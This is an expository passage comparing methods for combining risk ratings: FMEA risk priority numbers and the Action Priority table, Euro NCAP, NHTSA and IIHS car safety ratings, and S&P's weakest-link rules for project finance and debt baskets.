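Judging whether an RPN of 64 should rank above one of 40 requires a scale that attaches quantities to the ratings. Hospitals also use FMEA, and *Process failure mode and effects analysis for external beam radiotherapy* (Kornek and Bert, 2024) gives the scale used in the authors' German radiotherapy department. On that scale, a severity of 10 is a premature death and a 4 is mild side effects. An occurrence of 2 is once a year and a 4 is once a month. Checks miss 0.2% of failures at a detection rating of 2 and 1% at a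 rating of 4. A failure mode rated 10/2/2 therefore leads to a death about once in 500 years, and one rated 4/4/4 leads to mild side effects about once in eight years, which is 60 times as often. The RPN ranks the second failure mode higher, which is right only if a death is less than 60 times as bad as mild side effects.

The RPN can rank two equally severe failures in the wrong order. On the same scale, a daily failure (O = 8) that checks miss 0.2% of the time (D = 2) gets through about 0.7 times a year. A monthly failure (O = 4) that checks miss 2% of the time (D = 5) gets through about 0.2 times a year. Multiplying O by D gives 16 for the daily failure and 20 for the monthly one, so the daily failure has the lower RPN even though it gets through about three times as often.

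The steps on rating scales such as those for occurrence and detection are closer to ratios than to equal intervals, so the ratings behave like logarithms and should be added, not multiplied. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), from a group that works on particle therapy for cancer, calls these two scales "highly non-linear" but still multiplies the ratings for consistency and convenience.

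Engineers have made these criticisms for more than twenty years. Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, proposed a way of ranking failures that avoids converting verbal ratings to numbers, a step they called arbitrary. Bowles presented a broader critique at a reliability conference in 2003. The journal version, *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". Besides the use of ranks as quantities, it lists three faults, all of which are easy to check:

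- **Gaps.** The 1,000 possible combinations produce only 120 different RPNs. A product of numbers up to 10 cannot have a prime factor above 7, so 11, 13 and all their multiples are missing. There is nothing between 900 and 1,000, and only 17 of the 120 values are above 500.
- **Duplicates.** An RPN of 120 can come from 24 different combinations. One is 10/6/2, a threat to life that checks usually catch, and another is 2/6/10, a barely noticeable fault that they almost never catch.
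- **Uneven sensitivity.** When two ratings are 10, one more point on the third adds 100 to the RPN. When two ratings are 1, it adds 1.

Some users add a second rule to compensate. One option is to rank failure modes by severity times occurrence (S × O), which ignores detection. Radiotherapy guidance in the United States instead suggests treating any failure mode with a severity of 8 or more as high-risk, whatever its RPN, which works like a gate on severity.

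### The Action Priority table

Until 2019, a supplier that sold to both American and German carmakers often had to prepare two different FMEAs. That year, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), the US industry body, and its German counterpart, the Verband der Automobilindustrie (VDA), published a joint handbook. VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023), a white paper from the German body's quality centre, states that the Action Priority (AP) "replaces the risk priority number" (RPN). In slides presenting the change, AIAG and VDA (2019) used an RPN of 80, which 21 different combinations of ratings produce, to show that different combinations can have the same RPN.

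The AP is a grade that the team looks up in a table covering all 1,000 combinations. If the grade is High, the team must find a way to improve prevention or detection, or document why the current controls are adequate. It should do so if the grade is Medium, and could do so if it is Low. Published copies of the table differ in a few cells. The version below matches the totals Kornek and Bert report: 318 High, 214 Medium and 468 Low.

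| Occurrence | Severity 2–3 | Severity 4–6 | Severity 7–8 | Severity 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | Medium if D ≥ 5, otherwise Low | High if D ≥ 5, otherwise Medium | High | High |
| 6–7 | Low | Medium if D ≥ 2, otherwise Low | High if D ≥ 2, otherwise Medium | High |
| 4–5 | Low | Medium if D ≥ 7, otherwise Low | High if D ≥ 7, otherwise Medium | High if D ≥ 2, otherwise Medium |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium if D ≥ 5, otherwise Low | High if D ≥ 7, Medium if D is 5 or 6, otherwise Low |
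| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

A severity of 1 is always Low.

The handbook gives most emphasis to severity, then occurrence, then detection. In its table, a failure with a severity of 2 or 3 can never be High, however often it happens and however hard it is to catch. Occurrence also limits the rating, so the table does not rank failures strictly by severity. Even a failure with a severity of 10 is Low if its occurrence is 1.

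The next table applies both methods to some combinations. The pair 10/6/2 and 2/6/10 comes from Barsalou, as do 10/5/2, 2/10/5 and 5/2/10, which all have an RPN of 100.

| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 | Low |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 | Low |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 | High |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 | Low |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 100 | High |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 100 | Medium |
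| 5 | 2 | 10 | 100 | Low |
| 9 | 6 | 1 | 54 | High |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 210 | Low |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 120 | Low |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 160 | High |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 | Low |

The table clearly separates Barsalou's pair and grades an RPN of 54 above an RPN of 210. It rates both 10/2/2 and 4/4/4 as Low, so the trivial failure no longer ranks first, but the severe one still does not rank above it.

It also does not remove uneven sensitivity. Raising the occurrence from 3 to 4 in 10/3/4 moves the grade from Low to High. The Low grade in the last row depends entirely on the occurrence rating. No check would catch this life-threatening failure, so the grade is safe only if the cause almost never arises. That is hard to show, since Lonkar's calculation required about 3,000 error-free trials to establish a rate below one in a thousand.

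### Comparisons of the two methods

In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to real failure modes. Nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario listed 63 ways radiotherapy could go wrong, such as planning treatment on an old scan, and rated each one. A failure mode counted as high-risk under the traditional method if its RPN was in the top quarter or its severity was at least 8, and under the new method if its AP was High or Medium.

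The physicists did not always agree, so the researchers combined their ratings in three ways. The main analysis used the physicists' lowest occurrence rating, highest severity rating and average detection rating. With these ratings, the traditional method selected 30 of the 63 failure modes, and the AP table selected 7 of those 30. The two methods therefore differed on 23 of the 63, or 37%.

Most of the disagreement came from the severity rule that accompanies the RPN. The top quarter of RPNs contained 16 failure modes, including all 7 that the table selected, so the RPN alone and the table disagreed on only 9 (14%). The severity rule added the other 14 disagreements. Altogether, 19 failure modes had a severity of 8 or 9, and the table, which is supposed to put severity first, graded 16 of them Low, including a collision between the machine and a patient.

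Rangel and colleagues regard the shorter list as an advantage. Five of the failure modes that the severity rule added had RPNs below 27, because they were rare and easy to catch, and the traditional method took more than twice as long. With the traditional method, adding or removing failure modes also changes which ones fall in the top quarter, a flaw that the table avoids. But using the lowest of nine people's occurrence ratings pushes failures towards Low, and because the study did not compare either list with actual accidents, it is unclear whether the 23 dropped failure modes were safe to drop.

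They also suggest that the table is less affected by differences in scoring. The totals do not support this:

| Ratings used | Selected by the traditional method | Selected by the AP table |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all physicists | 24 | 8 |
| Worst rating from any physicist | 30 | 38 |
| Lowest occurrence, highest severity, average detection | 30 | 7 |

The number selected using the table ranged from 7 to 38, depending on how the ratings were combined. The number selected using the traditional method varied less, partly because that method always takes the top quarter.

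Simulations can test many more cases, although the ratings are artificial. Barsalou generated 10,000 combinations and compared the table with a rule that required action at an RPN of 100 or more. The RPN rule required action on 5,141 combinations, while the table graded 3,199 High and about 2,100 Medium. Using the table therefore reduces work only if a company acts on the Highs alone. If it also acts on the Mediums, the total amount of work is about the same, but the two methods disagree on 1,384 combinations (14%). Of these, 625 require action under the RPN rule but are graded Low in the table, and 759 are graded High or Medium but fall below the RPN threshold.

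Kornek and Bert drew 10,000 failure modes from a distribution based on 216 published radiotherapy ratings. Their program randomly improved occurrence or detection until each failure mode was acceptable. This took an average of 1.7 improvements per failure mode with the table and 3.6 with the RPN. But the RPN version ended with about 47% less remaining risk, measured as the sum of S × O, because they had chosen stricter cutoffs for it. They warn that such comparisons are somewhat arbitrary because the action levels of both methods are arbitrary. The table's lower workload is therefore weak evidence that it is better at finding the right failures.

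### Objections to the table

With only three grades, the table produces many ties. When applied to average ratings, it put 55 of the Ontario group's failure modes in Low and the other 8 in Medium, which doesn't help a team with time for only four improvements choose them. Defenders reply that the AP measures the need for action and was never meant to rank risks, and they can add that the RPN's finer distinctions are mostly false precision. Kornek and Bert cite a study in which the table made it easier for teams to agree, and another suggesting that differences between raters can change an RPN by a factor of up to 12. The defenders' reply is sound for deciding whether to act, but a team that can't deal with every High still needs another way to order them.

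The grade also depends heavily on the severity rating, which is hard to lower through engineering. Better prevention lowers the occurrence rating and better checks lower the detection rating, but making the effect milder usually takes a new design. A team that wants to avoid work may therefore be tempted to underrate severity. Changing the severity rating from 9 to 8 moves 9/4/4 from High to Medium, so "must" becomes "should". Six Sigma Kaizen, an undated website for practitioners, claims that teams already underrated severity under the RPN, but it offers no data.

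There is also pressure to lower the occurrence rating. Lowering occurrence by one point in 9/4/4 changes the grade from High to Low, a bigger drop than lowering severity by one point produces. Severity may also be one of the harder ratings to understate, because danger to life and breaches of the law now have fixed numbers. Rangel and colleagues found it easier to agree on severity and occurrence than on detection, even after discussion. If that holds in factories, the table gives the least emphasis to detection, the rating that people dispute most.

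Putting detection last also has a practical justification. Under the RPN, halving the detection rating lowers the score exactly as much as halving the occurrence rating, so a manufacturer can improve its score as much by adding an inspection as by preventing failures. With the table, prevention usually improves the result more. Rangel and colleagues argue that prevention should take priority, citing evidence that making an error impossible is more effective than trying to catch it.

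The table works only with the scales AIAG and VDA designed it for. Kornek and Bert found that a cause arising more than once a day is rated 7 for occurrence in the handbook but 9 or 10 in German radiotherapy guidance. If severity and detection are both rated 5, an occurrence rating of 7 gives Medium, while 9 or 10 gives High. The handbook advises users with other scales to review the table before using it. The Ontario group used a radiotherapy scale with the car industry's table, which further limits what its results show.

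Kornek and Bert's alternative is a weighted sum that each hospital can adjust:

y = 1.34 × S + 1.20 × O + 0.46 × D

The failure is High if y is at least 19.2, Medium if it is at least 15.5, and Low otherwise, except that it is Low regardless of y when severity or occurrence is 1. In the simulation, this rule required the same number of improvements as the car industry's table. Dividing y by 3 gives a weighted average, so an averaging rule with two exceptions can perform much like the cascade. The rule also treats the earlier examples more sensibly. A failure mode rated 10/2/2 scores 16.7 and is Medium, while one rated 4/4/4 scores 12 and is Low. Moving from 10/3/4 to 10/4/4 changes the result from Medium to High. Adding the ratings suits scales that behave like logarithms, although the weights still need a justification.

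Other critics object to the rest of the handbook. Richard Harpster wrote against the draft after AIAG opened it for comment in November 2017, predicting that the new design analysis would be "considerably less effective and much more inefficient" than the old one (quoted in Kluse, 2020, *A critical analysis of the AIAG-VDA FMEA*). He was objecting to the steps a team must complete before it rates anything. Kluse thinks the new process is more robust, but that it may put companies off because it is complex, needs special software and takes time to learn.

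### Numerical thresholds and release

Many organisations apply a pass/fail threshold to the RPN. A common textbook threshold is 100. A hospital study, *Investigating the Effect of Hospital Infection Control Informatization*, treats 125 as the conventional level for mandatory action, and another radiotherapy group used 200. Some carmakers require their suppliers to bring every RPN below a set number.

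Anackovski and colleagues, citing AIAG guidance from 2008, report that using an RPN threshold to decide whether action is needed is not recommended. The 2019 handbook drops the RPN, and its grades do not set a numerical limit for release either. A product can go ahead with a High grade if the team documents why its controls are adequate. For severities of 9 and 10, the handbook recommends that management at least review every High and Medium grade. AIAG and VDA's *English Translation Errata Sheet* (2020) adds that the risk and its grade stay the same if the team takes no action.

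The rule across a whole product is stricter than the rule for a single failure. Analysts do not average the lines of an FMEA, so one High calls for action or a written justification even if the other 300 lines are Low. In that respect the method resembles a weakest-link rule, and like that rule it does not account for accumulated risk, because 300 Low lines never add up to a High. Barsalou notes the related weakness that an FMEA does not consider failures caused by several events happening together.

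*J1739* (2021), the FMEA standard from the engineering society SAE International, introduced the AP table but, according to Barsalou, still lets companies use the RPN instead.

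## Car safety ratings

Carmakers use failure analysis while designing a car. Once the design is finished, independent programmes crash-test the car and publish a star rating for buyers. Legal standards, not these ratings, determine whether a manufacturer may sell the car, but manufacturers advertise their stars and improve their cars to earn more.

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) started with separate ratings, introduced an average with floors in 2009, and by 2016 had stopped using the average to set star ratings.

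### Why Euro NCAP combined its ratings

Euro NCAP began testing in 1997. It gave each car separate star ratings for protecting adult occupants and pedestrians, and added a third for children in 2003. Carsales, an Australian motoring site, reported that 97% of the cars tested in one year had five stars for adults, but none had even four for pedestrians.

*The Changing Outlook of Euro NCAP* (van Ratingen, 2008), by the organization's secretary general, gives the reasons for a new rating scheme. Most cars now did so well on adult protection that the rating was no longer very useful to buyers, and this success hid slower progress on pedestrian protection. The old ratings also ignored driver assistance, such as electronic stability control. A single overall rating would give buyers the simplest advice.

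The new scheme scored each car from 0 to 100% in four areas and took a weighted average. Adult protection had a weight of 50%, child and pedestrian protection 20% each, and driver assistance 10%. Euro NCAP considered equal weights but gave driver assistance the least because that area still contained few tests. A car then had to meet a threshold for the average and a floor in each area. The thresholds for five stars were to rise in steps:

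| | 2009 | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| Adult protection | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Child protection | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Pedestrian protection | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Driver assistance | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Van Ratingen justified the floors by saying that a car with a poor result in one area does not give good all-round protection. The average alone could not have ensured all-round protection, because a car with 0% for pedestrians and 100% for everything else would average 80%, enough for five stars even in 2012. The average still set a requirement beyond the floors, since a car that only just met every floor in 2012 would average 73% and miss five stars.

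Euro NCAP raised the thresholds gradually because it feared that a sudden drop in ratings would confuse buyers and discourage manufacturers. It applied the planned thresholds to 60 existing cars with five-star adult ratings, using estimates where test results were missing. Of these cars, 18 would have earned five stars under the 2009 thresholds, 4 under the 2010 thresholds, and none under the 2012 thresholds.

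### How a weak area cost a car its stars

The Chevrolet Cruze shows how the floors worked. Euro NCAP (2010) lists its 2009 scores as 96% for adults, 84% for children, 34% for pedestrians and 71% for driver assistance. Its weighted average was

0.5 × 96 + 0.2 × 84 + 0.2 × 34 + 0.1 × 71 = 78.7%

These scores met all the five-star thresholds for 2009. In 2010 the Cruze's average would still have been high enough, but its pedestrian score of 34% was below the new minimum of 40%, so it would have received four stars. Only raising the pedestrian score by at least six points would have restored the fifth star. The 2012 plan required a pedestrian score of 50% even for four stars, so the car would have received three.

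The next table applies the planned thresholds to the Cruze and three other cars from the same list, keeping their 2009 scores.

| Car | Adult | Child | Pedestrian | Assistance | Average | Stars in 2009 / 2010 / 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet Cruze | 96 | 84 | 34 | 71 | 78.7 | 5 / 4 / 3 |
| Audi A4 | 93 | 84 | 39 | 71 | 78.2 | 5 / 4 / 3 |
| Audi Q5 | 92 | 84 | 32 | 71 | 76.3 | 5 / 4 / 3 |
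| BMW X1 | 87 | 86 | 63 | 71 | 80.4 | 5 / 5 / 5 |

The BMW protects adults least well of the four cars but is the only one that would have kept five stars throughout. The Audi A4 falls one point short of the 2010 minimum.

### From an average with floors to floors alone

By January 2016 the average no longer affected the star rating, which depended on the floors alone. Euro NCAP's *Assessment Protocol* (2016) uses the average only to rank cars for the annual "best in class" awards. In effect, each area earns its own number of stars and the car gets the lowest of them, which is a weakest-link rule applied to grades. The floors serve the same purpose as Smith's curves for river water, since they define which scores in different areas are equally good. In 2016, for example, 60% for pedestrians counted the same as 80% for adults.

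Most of the floors for five stars continued to rise. In 2016, a car needed at least 80% for adults, 75% for children, 60% for pedestrians and 50% for driver assistance. Euro NCAP's *Assessment Protocol* (2021) set the floors for 2023 and 2024 at 80% for adults and children and 70% for pedestrians and driver assistance.

Euro NCAP adds up the points from several tests in each area, so a car could make up for poor chest protection in one crash with good results in another and still meet the area's minimum score. The 2021 protocol therefore limits a car to four stars if any key body region, such as the driver's chest, gets a red rating, even when the car meets every minimum.

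### The protocol from 2026

In 2026 Euro NCAP replaced the four areas with four stages, which follow a crash from before it happens to the rescue afterwards. Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) gives these floors for five stars:

| Stage | What it covers | 2026 | 2027 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Driving | Monitoring of driver and occupants, speed and steering assistance | 60% | 70% | 80% |
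| Crash Avoidance | Avoiding frontal, lane-departure and low-speed collisions | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Crash Protection | Frontal, side and rear impacts, and impacts with pedestrians and cyclists | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Post-Crash Safety | Information for rescuers, emergency calls, getting people out | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Every floor drops by ten percentage points for each star below five. The protocol calls this the "worst score principle", so Euro NCAP has kept the floors. After the two-year transition, the five-star floors will be nominally higher than before, at 80% in every stage.

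However, the new rules are looser in two respects. First, Euro NCAP now lets a car use up to five surplus points from one of the first three stages to make up a shortfall in a neighbouring one. Suppose a car in 2028 scores 76% for Safe Driving, 90% for Crash Avoidance, 79% for Crash Protection and 85% for Post-Crash Safety. It can move four points from Crash Avoidance to Safe Driving and one to Crash Protection, which raises its rating from four stars to five. Euro NCAP says it introduced this mainly to make the rating mathematically more stable. Stability matters because Euro NCAP rounds stage scores down, so 79.879% becomes 79%. It also says that technologies in neighbouring stages partly address the same crashes, which is a reason to allow some compensation between them.

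Second, Euro NCAP no longer sets separate minimum scores for protecting children and people outside the car. If a car falls short of the requirements for carrying children, Euro NCAP subtracts the missing points from its Crash Protection score. Impacts with pedestrians and cyclists count for 20 of the 100 points in that stage. A car that gets fewer than 10 of those 20 points also loses the 20 points available in another stage for avoiding frontal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists.

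Even so, a car could get only 5 of the 20 impact points and still earn five stars in 2026. It would need 75 of the other 80 points for Crash Protection and 70 of the remaining 80 for Crash Avoidance, and no body region could be rated red. The 2023 rules required 70% in the area covering people outside the car. The tests have also changed, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but merging a component into a larger one weakens the minimum score required for it.

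FIA Region I (2026) reported in July that the first two cars rated under the new protocol, the BMW iX3 and the Zeekr 7GT, both received five stars. Two cars are too few to show whether the new protocol is stricter in practice.

Euro NCAP still calculates a weighted average, now with half the weight on Crash Protection, but uses it only for the "best in class" ranking. Lonkar recommended a similar approach, in which an average ranks only systems that have already met the critical requirements.

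### The US government's star rating

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses an average without floors. NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008) explains how it combines frontal crashes, side crashes and rollovers. For each, NHTSA divides the car's risk by a baseline of 15%, roughly the average for cars at the time, and then calculates

overall relative risk = (5 × frontal + 4 × side + 3 × rollover) ÷ 12

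The weights are each crash type's share of injuries to belted occupants, so the weighted average estimates a car's overall injury risk relative to the average car. Death rates serve a similar purpose in Canada's air index. A car with half the usual risk in frontal crashes and the usual risk in the others scores 0.79, which means its occupants should suffer about 21% fewer injuries than average.

But this average can hide a bad result. Suppose a car has a 6% risk of injury in both frontal and side crashes and a 40% risk of rolling over in a single-vehicle crash. Its relative risks are 0.40, 0.40 and 2.67. The rollover risk earns one star, but the overall figure of 0.97 would earn four stars on the bands NHTSA set for crash tests. Some commenters on the plan feared this, and NHTSA continued to publish the separate results alongside the overall score.

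NHTSA puts a warning symbol next to a car's rating if a test reveals a safety concern, such as leaking fuel or a door that opens during the test. NHTSA states that these concerns do not enter the overall score, so a car can have both a high star rating and a warning.

NHTSA decided to average the seats equally within each type of crash, as Ford suggested. General Motors had proposed weighting each seat by how often someone sits in it, which would reflect expected injuries more closely and give the driver far more weight than a passenger. NHTSA thought those weights would give manufacturers too little reason to fit advanced safety systems for every seat.

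### The insurers' award

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, rates cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor on each test. It does not average these ratings, and gives an award only to cars that reach a set grade in every test on its list.

The requirements for 2026, as IIHS (2026) describes them, are:

| Test | Top Safety Pick | Top Safety Pick+ |
|---|---|---|
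| Small overlap front crash | Good | Good |
| Moderate overlap front crash | Good | Good |
| Side crash | Good | Good |
| Headlights | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Avoiding pedestrians | Acceptable | Good |
| Avoiding other vehicles | Not required | Acceptable |

By March, 45 vehicles had earned the higher award and 18 the lower one. A single grade can decide whether a vehicle gets an award. IIHS (2026) later gave the higher award to Hyundai Palisades built after November 2025, when Hyundai changed the rear seat-belt buckles. Palisades built earlier get neither award because they are rated only "acceptable" in the moderate overlap test.

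### The small-overlap test

In 2012 IIHS introduced a test in which a car hits a barrier at 40 mph with only the outer 25% of its front on the driver's side. This imitates clipping a tree, a pole or another car. The barrier misses most of the structure that normally absorbs a frontal crash, and at first most models were rated marginal or poor. IIHS added the test to its award criteria in 2013.

Cars improved quickly. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating. IIHS next wanted to know whether the person in the other front seat had benefited. It took seven small SUVs, all rated good on the driver's side, and ran the test on the passenger's side:

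| Model | Passenger-side rating | Structure compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion; a door-hinge pillar tore off |
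| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion; the door opened |

Only one of the seven vehicles rated good on the driver's side also earned a good rating on the passenger side. The Rogue and the RAV4 had visibly different structures on the two sides. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but IIHS thought their makers had probably strengthened only the driver's side, using thicker or different materials.

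Not every difference between the driver and passenger sides reflects a design choice. The gaps for the Tucson and the CR-V were small enough to be normal variation between tests. The steering wheel and pedals need supports, which also brace the driver's side. The Encore lost its good rating because a dummy's head slid between two airbags, although the car's structure held up equally well on both sides.

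IIHS also ran the older moderate overlap test, which uses 40% of the car's width, on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did well. IIHS noted that countries that drive on the left run this test on the right-hand side, so manufacturers who sell the same model worldwide have to protect both sides. No other organisation ran the small overlap test, in which the RAV4 was good on one side and poor on the other. These results cover only two models, but they support the explanation that manufacturers improved what someone tested.

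David Zuby of IIHS said the institute had encouraged automakers to start with the driver's side if that meant improving more vehicles sooner, so those that did had not necessarily done anything underhand. IIHS had tested that side because every car on the road has a driver but not always a passenger. General Motors had used similar reasoning to argue for giving passengers less weight. The small overlap test gave them zero weight because it covered only the driver's side.

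A strict rule can catch weaknesses only in the components it measures. IIHS could have demanded an even better driver-side result without helping passengers, and an average would also have missed weak passenger-side protection. In 2017 IIHS added a passenger-side rating and required at least an acceptable grade on it for the 2018 Top Safety Pick+.

Results soon improved. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reported one acceptable and two marginal ratings for the other three, and no marginal or poor structural ratings. Midsize cars are only loosely comparable with the SUVs, but in April 2018 five of seven newly tested small SUVs also earned good ratings, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*.

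The Ford Escape was the only one of the seven to fail. Fortune (2018) reported that it was rated acceptable on the driver's side but poor on the passenger's side because Ford had reinforced only the driver's side. Autoblog (2018) reported 10 inches of intrusion at the upper door-hinge pillar on the passenger's side and 5 inches on the driver's side.

The back seat has a similar history. Most models had been rated good in the moderate overlap test for over a decade when IIHS updated it in 2022 to include rear passengers. In *Large pickups offer strong side protection but falter in back seat safety*, IIHS rated three of four 2023 trucks poor overall and the fourth marginal, largely because of the results for the rear passenger. Every injury measure for the driver was good or acceptable. No minivan had earned an award by March 2026, and IIHS said the back seat was still a problem for many of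 them.

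## Credit ratings of projects and baskets of debt

A credit rating estimates the risk of one event, a borrower's failure to pay, whereas a car's star rating summarises several kinds of protection. S&P Global Ratings (S&P) says that its rating of a particular debt assesses default risk and may also reflect the lender's priority for repayment and how much the lender would recover. Moody's (2022) considers both the likelihood of default and the loss that would follow. Probability theory can therefore show when it is right to rate a debt by its weakest component.

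S&P's grades run from AAA through AA, A and BBB to BB, B and lower. Plus and minus signs split most grades into three notches, and lower-case letters mark intermediate assessments used to reach the final rating. Debt rated BBB− or above is investment grade. Many funds and insurers hold little debt rated lower, so a one-notch difference can determine whether a project finds lenders. The grades rank borrowers and do not correspond to fixed default rates, so the percentages in the examples below are only illustrations.

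### The weaker phase of a project

A company that exists only to build and run one toll road or power plant has no other business. Its lenders have little or no claim on its owners, so they depend on the cash the project earns. S&P Global Ratings currently rates such projects under its *General Project Finance Rating Methodology* (2022), which assesses their construction and operation separately.

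For a project's operations phase, S&P grades business risk, or how volatile the cash flow is, from 1 (lowest) to 12. It then forecasts, over the life of the debt, the debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash available for debt payments divided by the payments due. S&P uses only the lowest ratio at this stage, because it "highlights the riskiest period during the operations phase". Suppose a project with a business risk of 5 has a ratio of 2.00 for nineteen years and 1.20 for one year. The average, 1.96, would put it in the "a" range, but the minimum puts it in "bb".

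Higher coverage can make up for higher business risk, up to a point. A "bbb" assessment requires a minimum ratio of 1.10 at the lowest business risk, 1.30 at a risk of 5 or 6, and 2.50 at a risk of 9 or 10, but no ratio is high enough at 11 or 12. S&P then adjusts the result for cash reserves, refinancing and other matters. A project that performs well under stress and has a high median ratio can gain up to three notches, so years of higher coverage also affect the result. S&P Global Ratings' *RFC Process Summary* (2022), a reply to comments on the draft criteria, explains that S&P prefers the median to the mean because unusual years can distort a mean.

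S&P gives a project's construction two grades from 1 to 6, one for the difficulty and management of the work and one for the funding. Ample funding partly makes up for difficult work. If the work is graded 5, the construction assessment is bbb− with the best funding and bb− with funding graded 4. But if the available funds would not cover the costs of a scenario with delays and overruns, the assessment can't exceed b−, even if the work is simple.

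S&P gives a project the lower of its construction and operation assessments. In one of its examples, a project assessed at bb+ for construction and bbb− for operation gets bb+. After completion it can rise to bbb−, which is investment grade. In another example, a project assessed at bbb for construction and bbb− for operation gets bbb− even during construction.

The stated reason for this rule is that the assessment covers the project's full life. S&P's earlier criteria had the same rule, and the law firm Pinsent Masons described its aim as reflecting credit quality during the project's "weakest period". The rule measures the highest risk at any stage, not the total across stages. If a project has a 3% chance of default during construction and, once built, a 3% chance of default during operation, the total is 1 − 0.97², or 5.9%. A finished project with the same 3% operating risk would get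 the same grade, although it no longer faces any construction risk.

When a project involves several construction jobs, S&P Global Ratings normally bases its grade on the weakest one. It may leave out a job whose failure would not lower the operations assessment, unless the rest of the project depends on that job. A short road, for example, may earn almost nothing by itself but still connect a whole network. S&P assesses the jobs' funding in total if they can all draw on the same money, and otherwise uses the worst-funded job.

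### Contractors and buyers

A project can also fail because a company it depends on fails. S&P Global Ratings treats a contractor, supplier or buyer as material if its failure would lower the assessment of the project, and bases a ceiling for the project on that party's creditworthiness. A supplier of a common commodity may not be material, because the project can buy elsewhere.

Most building contractors are material, because a project that finishes late or over budget may be unable to pay its debt. The ceiling can be up to six notches above the contractor's rating, depending on how hard the work is and how the money available to replace the contractor compares with the cost of doing so. The next table applies S&P's scale to an invented project with a construction assessment of bbb+ and a contractor rated BB.

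| Situation | Ceiling | Construction assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler work, funds 1.1 times the replacement cost | bbb+ | bbb+ |
| Difficult work, funds 1.1 times the replacement cost | bbb− | bbb− |
| Funds below the replacement cost | bb | bb |
| No possible replacement | bb | bb |

The contractor is equally likely to fail in every row. Its failure would do the least damage where the work is simple and there is money for a replacement, so the project's rating there can be up to four notches above the contractor's. If nobody else could do the job, the project's rating could be no higher than the contractor's.

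S&P is stricter about buyers, such as a utility that has agreed to take all of a plant's power. It argues that the failure of a material buyer "directly affects the project's cash flows and its ability to repay its debt", and that nothing can fully mitigate this risk. S&P therefore sets a ceiling close to the buyer's rating unless the project would earn the same assessment without the contract. If an irreplaceable buyer is in distress but keeps paying for the output, S&P may set the ceiling two notches above the buyer's rating, because a company that defaults on its bonds may still pay for electricity.

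### Baskets of debt

In a first-to-default basket, an investor earns interest for taking on the risk of several borrowers and loses money as soon as any one of them defaults. S&P used to give such a basket the rating of its lowest-rated borrower.

Suppose five borrowers each have a 1% chance of defaulting within a year. The investor's chance of a loss depends on how far the defaults coincide:

- If all five always default together, it is 1%.
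- If they default independently, it is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%.
- If no two ever default in the same year, it is 5 × 1%, or 5%.

These figures follow from the bounds for a chain of components, with chances of failure in place of chances of success. Giving the basket the rating of its weakest borrower is correct only if the defaults always coincide. If ten borrowers each have a 1% chance of default and are independent, the chance of a loss is 9.6%, but the basket's rating would still correspond to 1%.

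The error is small when one borrower is much riskier than the rest. If one has a 3% chance of default and four others have 0.1% each, the chance of a loss is between 3% and 3.4%.

GlobalCapital's *S&P Reviews Weakest-Link Approach*, an undated trade-press article probably from the early 2000s, reports that many market participants considered the rule too lenient and open to abuse. Tony Morris, a trader at UBS Warburg, said a diversified basket of five single-A companies automatically got an A, although its risk was closer to BBB or BBB−. S&P was considering a method that would reflect the basket's diversity, as other agencies' methods did. Mark Stainton of Deutsche Bank expected the change to have only a modest effect, because investors also looked at the individual borrowers and the interest the market demanded from them.

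Fitch, another agency, rated such securities by Monte Carlo simulation, according to GlobalCapital's *Fitch Expects To Tweak CDO Rating Methodology*. A computer generates thousands of random futures in which each borrower defaults or survives, and counts how often the investor loses money. S&P also used simulation for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of debt whose losses fall on different investors in a fixed order. GlobalCapital's *Standard & Poor's CDO Evaluator* lists three inputs to S&P's model: each debt's default probability, the share investors would recover, and the dependence between each pair of defaults.

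S&P used low correlations between firms, 0.2 within an industry and 0.075 across industries, according to GlobalCapital's *S&P updates criteria, CDOs on negative watch*. The Gaussian copula, a common model of joint default, gives each borrower a normally distributed measure of financial health and assumes that the borrower defaults when this measure falls below a threshold. In that model, the chance of loss on the five-borrower basket is 4.7% if the correlation is 0.2 and 4.8% if it is 0.075. Rating the basket by its weakest borrower would therefore understate the risk by a factor of more than four.

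The correlations are uncertain. GlobalCapital's *S&P's New CDO Rating Model* describes another revision, in which S&P cut the correlation within industries from 30% to 15% and raised the correlation between industries from zero to 5%. Changes of this size hardly affect a first-to-default basket, but they matter much more when investors lose money only if several parties default.

### Guarantees

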